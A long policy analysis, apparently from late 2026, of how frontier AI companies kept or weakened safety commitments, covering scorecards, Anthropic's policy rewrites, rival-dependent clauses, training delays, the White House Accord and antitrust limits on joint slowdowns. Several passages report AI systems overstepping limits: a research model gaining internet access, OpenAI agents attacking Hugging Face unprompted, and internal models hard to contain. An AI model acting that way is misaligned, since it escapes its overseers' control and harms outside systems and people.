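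Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese law also requires public-facing models that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment before release, although regulation has so far focused more on content and security than on catastrophic risks.

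Outsiders can see very little of this testing. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not released the results, so an auditor who relied on public documents would give it no credit for them.

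Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was short, but it is another example of restraint that a count of frameworks misses.

### Independent scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

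| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek got a failing grade even though it never signed the Seoul commitments. A company that promised very little and did exactly what it promised would also get a low grade.

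The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the experts may have had more favourable information about the companies that did. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer, but the experts also criticised its conduct, including the use of its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of people, some of them minors. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

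Companies get credit on two of the indicators for cooperating with the institute. One records whether a company answered the questionnaire, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These indicators are a small part of the Index but have little to do with how safely a company trains its models.

Other scorecards exist, but they are not fully independent, so two that agree may be relying on the same evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks, gave the Future of Life Institute indicators and evidence for the part of the Index on those frameworks. The institute also used a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman.

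### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a major release, describing the model's abilities, its risks and the tests they ran, but some cards come late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. When a company decides for itself which models count as experimental or frontier, it can delay or skip a report without admitting that it broke a promise.

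Companies can also fall behind on promises in their own frameworks. In its current framework, Meta promises to publish a document describing how it intends each frontier model to behave, followed by tests of whether the model does so. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no such document for Meta's Muse Spark model.

A company can report on time even if its testing was late. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Testing before release helps protect the public, but these tests came too late to warn OpenAI's staff about the dangers of internal use. No other company disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI may have been criticised for a common practice because it was more open about it.

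The outside testers are not always independent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay them, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish what they find. The experts also noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

### What published documents cannot show

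Auditors who see only public documents cannot verify companies' claims. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this limitation and assumes that official reports are true. Its AI Safety Index, for example, repeats Anthropic's statement that it had put most of its safety framework into operation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit, and outsiders cannot tell how much work remained.

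If managers overruled a safety warning, the public might never hear of it. The institute's experts noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of executives. Auditors with access to internal records could check whether a warning had been overruled. Anthropic's framework provides for outside reviews of whether the company followed its own procedures. The audits promised in the White House Accord could also help if the auditors get access to internal records.

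Documents also rarely show whether a promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making each commitment, what they did about it and whether this differed from what they would have done anyway. Without that comparison, auditors give companies as much credit for existing practices as for new precautions.

An audit can also miss promises that a company has since weakened or dropped. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, so an auditor who checked only their current policies could find full compliance.

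The promises that would cost companies the most money are the hardest to audit. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators concerns stopping a training run or withholding a finished model. The Seoul counts record whether a company published a framework, which takes some staff time but doesn't reduce sales. A company could have done well in all of these audits without facing a choice between keeping a promise and protecting its profits. Outsiders might not notice when a company did face that choice, because companies rarely define their danger thresholds in numbers.

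## Company policies rewritten under competition

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, and dropped the promise in February 2026. This is the best-documented case of a developer withdrawing an expensive safety commitment, because Anthropic published every version of its policy and explained most of the changes. Other developers have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors are careless. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026 for safety reasons.

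### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its pause commitment lasted through three revisions, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

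Anthropic later widened the exception to this promise. In 2023, it said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. As Williams and Freund note, the 2024 version covered any competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary commercial rival could trigger it. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would press the US government to regulate the danger.

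Anthropic also dropped smaller promises shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, by the time it reached ASL-3. It withdrew that promise in March 2025. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without those tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated. Days before the release, Anthropic had also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that criminals were more likely to get past the model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy from an employee.

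However, Anthropic carried out the most demanding commitment that had come due under its policy. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all took precautions but no one gains by acting alone. It argues that a company that paused alone would let less careful developers take the lead and could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment before any competitor had forced it to choose.

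The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry also protect model weights well enough to resist theft by governments, but does not promise to do so alone.

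Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not binding. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks competitors already create.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three commitments whose terms depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

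| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
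| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No delay required |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the others.

The first commitment can delay Anthropic only while it has a lead. If Anthropic considered a two-month lead insignificant and were five months ahead of a competitor that kept working, it would have to wait at most three months. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this commitment may seldom apply.

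The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose each competitor independently has a 70% chance of being able to show that its model is safe. The chance that all of them could do so would be 49% with two competitors, but only 24% with four. This commitment would therefore be more likely to take effect with fewer competitors.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. It would then have had to pause under the old policy, but may continue under the new one.

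### Later versions and a moving threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause even when the appendix does not require it, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic could therefore consider a pause and reject it without breaking a promise.

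Other revisions strengthened the policy or had mixed effects. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological weapons. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace a scarce, world-class specialist, a higher bar than significantly helping a team. But the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the earlier text required far greater harm.

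Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research most often. Until February 2026, the test was whether a model could fully do a junior researcher's job. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the test with one that was harder for a model to meet, and removed the requirement to argue in detail that the risks were acceptable.

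Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the new threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress runs at twice its previous rate, or is expected to, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. At that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, so if a normal year's improvements are equivalent to nine times as much training compute, a year at double speed would be equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

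In a filing dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached this threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an earlier version of the filing, in which the company said it might soon do so and admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice faster progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had independently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, largely with the help of AI.

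Anthropic's admission that a model had crossed a threshold supports one argument for the rewrite. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to make such an admission, because it could have led to a pause. Under the new policy, the main consequences are security projects, closer monitoring and outside review, and Anthropic made the admission days before its stock market listing. But the admission may have been easier because it no longer obliged the company to stop. The two commitments to delay also seem not to have applied in November, since competitors were close and Anthropic could hardly have had strong evidence that all of them were safe.

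### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) said that three problems together had made the old policy unworkable:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials did not clearly show that it was high, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
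- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

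Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the third, partly because they already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company.

Williams and Freund still had several concerns. A real pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, whereas admitting to a serious danger in a report while still selling the product probably would not. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund thought it could have promised more unilaterally, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and pushed harder for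 the regulation that its argument implied was needed.

Anthropic could also have kept the commitment until a competitor tested it. This would have preserved a pause's value as a warning for longer. But changing the commitment during a crisis would have given the public no notice, and outsiders could have relied on the promise until the day it failed.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's main complaint is that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based decisions. He argues that this made future agreements harder for every developer, though he credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. In a later post, he called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

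Criticism grew as the listing approached. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers cited the dropped pause commitment, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all object for the same reason. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and signed the statement, also accused Anthropic of telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

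### What other developers' policies say about rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI was a non-profit when it made this promise. By mid-2026 investors valued it at about $852 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, so keeping the promise would now cost them an enormous amount. A breach is also hard to prove, because OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are, and it left the details to be worked out case by case.

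OpenAI's charter would have made the company compete less if a rival was careful. Newer policies instead let developers take fewer precautions if a rival is careless.

| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI stops competing and helps it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
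| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | DeepMind may not adopt them either |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools already give the same dangerous help | Meta's model may not reach the risk threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements |

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the strictest conditions for adjusting safeguards in response to a rival. The company must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind reasoned that some protections do little good unless every developer adopts them, and Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

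In Meta's 2025 framework, the risk threshold itself depended on what competitors' models could do. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, Meta's would no longer qualify, and Meta would not have to announce an exception. Outsiders would therefore find this shift much harder to notice than a change under OpenAI's clause.

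xAI's August 2025 framework set some of its limits as test scores, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. Such a limit does not depend on rivals and is easy to check. But it measures how often a model refuses, which reveals little about the harm it could do once somebody got past the refusals.

These clauses can also trigger one another. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of one careless rival, that might meet the condition in another developer's policy for lowering its own.

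### Delays that cost something

Anthropic made its first costly safety decision before it had a written policy. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

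Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release between February and June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. In a public exchange described in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also cited the company's strict filtering of biology questions and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose own list included version 3.0, computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. thezvi agrees that the choices on Amodei's list involved sacrifices but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

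In November, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also moved technical staff to safety work and paused the general release of new frontier models. If a lead over competitors is typically three months, a six-week delay is equal to half of it.

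No outsider can check the delay directly, because only Anthropic knew the original date. But Tech Trenches notes that the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement could have brought legal penalties. The delay was therefore probably real, but its cost is uncertain. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November and could use idle training chips to serve customers. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day. The rise therefore does not measure what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly did not treat it as a disaster.

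Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The company is thus willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals must do the same, as the race models would predict.

OpenAI's pauses were shorter. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that GPT-6 Astra's training stopped for just over two weeks, and that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-September. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described this second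 pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and now runs frontier training without live internet access.

The September pause followed an incident, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay without one would be. A developer that has lost control of a model has self-interested reasons to stop, including legal liability and possible damage to its systems. Still, OpenAI stopped its most capable models for 11 days while competitors kept working.

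Apart from Anthropic's decision in 2022, all these delays were short enough for the company to stay at or near the frontier. None shows what a developer would do if safety required it to wait a year.

### What employees said

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it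 safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

The report does not show what proportion of employees held these views. But many own shares and would lose money from a long delay, which makes their doubts more credible. Some had already resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called its culture "broken".

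Employees can discourage companies from breaking promises because companies compete to hire them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once several have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic could face the same pressure if safety-minded researchers came to prefer a rival. The pressure would be weaker if they left frontier developers altogether, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged them to do in October.

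Employees also need information to act as a check. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised all staff with regular security clearance the full text of each Risk Report. Since July, it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change may be reasonable for security, but fewer people can now compare what the company knows with what it publishes.

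### Which explanations fit

Rivals' progress is the explanation that best fits the policies' wording. Anthropic gave it as the main reason for version 3.0 of its policy, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By April 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had written comparisons with other developers into their frameworks. But companies have an interest in blaming their rivals, and Anthropic conceded that no rival had yet put it in the position it feared.

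Revenue growth is harder to test as an explanation. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the pause commitment, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion when it withdrew the commitment. The blog accepts that the dates do not prove a connection. Anthropic's value rose throughout these years, so almost any later decision would coincide with a higher valuation. Growth alone is also not enough to make a company break a promise. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards during that period.

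Revenue and rivalry are also hard to separate, since a rival's better model matters to a company largely because it takes away customers. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

Plans to go public do not explain the February rewrite well, because Anthropic submitted its draft paperwork about three months later, although it may have been preparing for some time. If anything, the listing made the company more open. John Coffee, a securities-law expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, explained that disclosing risks limits a company's liability if a disaster occurs. Anthropic disclosed both the training delay and the crossed threshold in its filings. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public", but the company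 had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

Politics probably influenced the change through the lack of regulation, as Anthropic said. Government pressure is doubtful as a direct cause. Version 3.0 came out the day the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. But that dispute concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the pause commitment did not cover. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also dates one of the new policy's goals to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum, so Anthropic had already written at least part of the policy.

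The difficulty of measuring thresholds explains why Anthropic repeatedly changed its definition of automated research, especially the change made two weeks after it said it could barely rule out having reached the old threshold, but not why it dropped its pause commitment. When Anthropic was unsure about biological weapons in 2025, it assumed the worst and applied the safeguards, at what it later called a reasonable cost. Uncertainty became a reason to drop the commitment only when assuming the worst might have required safeguards that Anthropic could not build, or a pause that its rivals would not join.

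The evidence suggests that Anthropic changed its commitments mostly because the next step would have put it at a competitive disadvantage. It kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing and withdrew promises about those that might have forced it to stop. Close rivals and the lack of regulation both increased the disadvantage of stopping.

### How much a few cases can prove

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause commitments. If half of all such commitments survived competition, and each company decided independently, the chance of all four doing this would be only about 6%. But many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and all four faced the same competitors and politics. If they are effectively one case, the chance is 50%, and the pattern is very weak evidence of how often commitments fail.

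Researchers also lack a good comparison group, such as similar companies with fewer rivals or the same company when it had a long lead. Successful restraint is harder to see than failure, because a company that cancels a dangerous training run may never mention it, while anyone can compare two versions of a published policy.

A few cases can still refute sweeping claims. Anthropic had an unusual governance structure, founders who cared about safety and a reputation for caution, yet it withdrew its most demanding public promise, so those features are not enough to make a commitment last. The delays of 2022 and 2026 also refute the claim that competing developers never give anything up for safety.

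Anthropic's clearest sacrifices did not depend on its pause commitment. It withheld Claude a year before making the commitment. Nine months after dropping the commitment, it delayed its next model. Amodei now writes that if the company ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop", but he sets no threshold for that judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI made a newer promise in September 2026, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither was providing it in full, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

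## Joint agreements, antitrust law and binding rules

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, which is largely why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. In 2026 the leading developers signed a joint safety agreement, and several of their chief executives called for a joint slowdown. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down, so supporters of a slowdown increasingly want laws that would impose one on all developers.

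### The White House Accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The Accord therefore covers the five developers with the most computing power and their main chip supplier. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

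Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
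- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, banks and manufacturers already use similar arrangements so that managers are not the only people judging their own controls. But the Accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and creates no official certificate. Business Standard points out that it also sets no common testing method. The auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass easily if those controls worked as designed.

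The Accord also does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before. Nor would it have required OpenAI to cancel the release of a model over safety concerns, which the company did the day before the signing, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress.

The original text had no deadlines, but the signatories agreed on some when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording about the board committee is weaker. Companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration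 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These dates will make the Accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. Outsiders will soon know whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds. The Accord sets no date for finishing an audit, and the reports go to the board.

The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor xAI belonged to the Forum in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft were members that year and could therefore help write the Accord's standards, although they have not signed it.

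Who chooses the auditor can affect whether flaws are found. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, but the team doing the work could depend heavily on the contract. Suppose three auditors would find a given flaw with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40%. If the company picks the most lenient one, the flaw has a 60% chance of going unnoticed. If an outside body assigns one of the three at random, the chance falls to 33%. Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules, described by The Decoder, includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, but the Accord does not.

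### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request addressed one of the main weaknesses in any agreement, because a pause that nobody can verify is hard to sustain.

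Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Second, a group of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

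He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If safety research depends on studying the newest models, as he suggests, a long halt would help less than a slower pace.

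Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the supporters and notes that Huang had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Huang's opposition is unsurprising because his company supplies chips, but he did sign the Accord, which does not call for a slowdown.

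The US and Chinese governments, whose support the plan most needed, both rejected it. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude China from AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In his November essay, Amodei called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Safety research would presumably continue during the wait, as it does under Anthropic's 14-day rule.

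The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI can build AI. If a developer needs b months to build a new model with the previous one's help, and must first wait w months, it can produce at most

12/(b + w) generations a year.

A three-month wait between generations would slow a developer that needs six months per generation from 2 generations a year to 1.3, and one that needs a single month from 12 to 3. However fast the research became, a developer could never exceed four generations a year. The rule would therefore slow development most where Amodei sees the most danger. These figures overstate the slowdown, though, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

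### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

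The objection is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost. If outside evaluation and reporting cost $50 million a year, that would be a tenth of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million a year, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate. The American Conservative argues that such costs would crush new companies.

A speed limit, by contrast, would apply to models that advance the frontier, so a company several months behind could keep working at full speed and narrow the gap. Anthropic would gain if the limit stopped OpenAI or Google from overtaking it, but it would also lose the chance to extend its own lead. The charge of regulatory capture therefore applies to some parts of Amodei's plan much more than others. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small companies from paperwork, though not from rules about dangerous models.

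Critics also worry about the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but ignored who would control the officials with power to stop it. Officials could indeed use a power to block training for political ends. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit that danger, whereas a voluntary agreement would leave the same decisions to executives.

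### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the most obvious kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If developers agreed to hold back better models, customers would be left with worse ones for longer, so a court might see the agreement as a limit on output, whatever its purpose.

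Having only a few leading developers makes a joint agreement easier to monitor and keep, but it also makes antitrust authorities more suspicious of the agreement. If the five leaders slowed down together, their customers would have few good alternatives, whereas customers could easily go elsewhere if those five were among sixty similar developers.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. European law also restricts agreements that hold back technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million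 for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Although that agreement made cars dirtier and an agreement to slow AI would aim to reduce harm, both limit technical development.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

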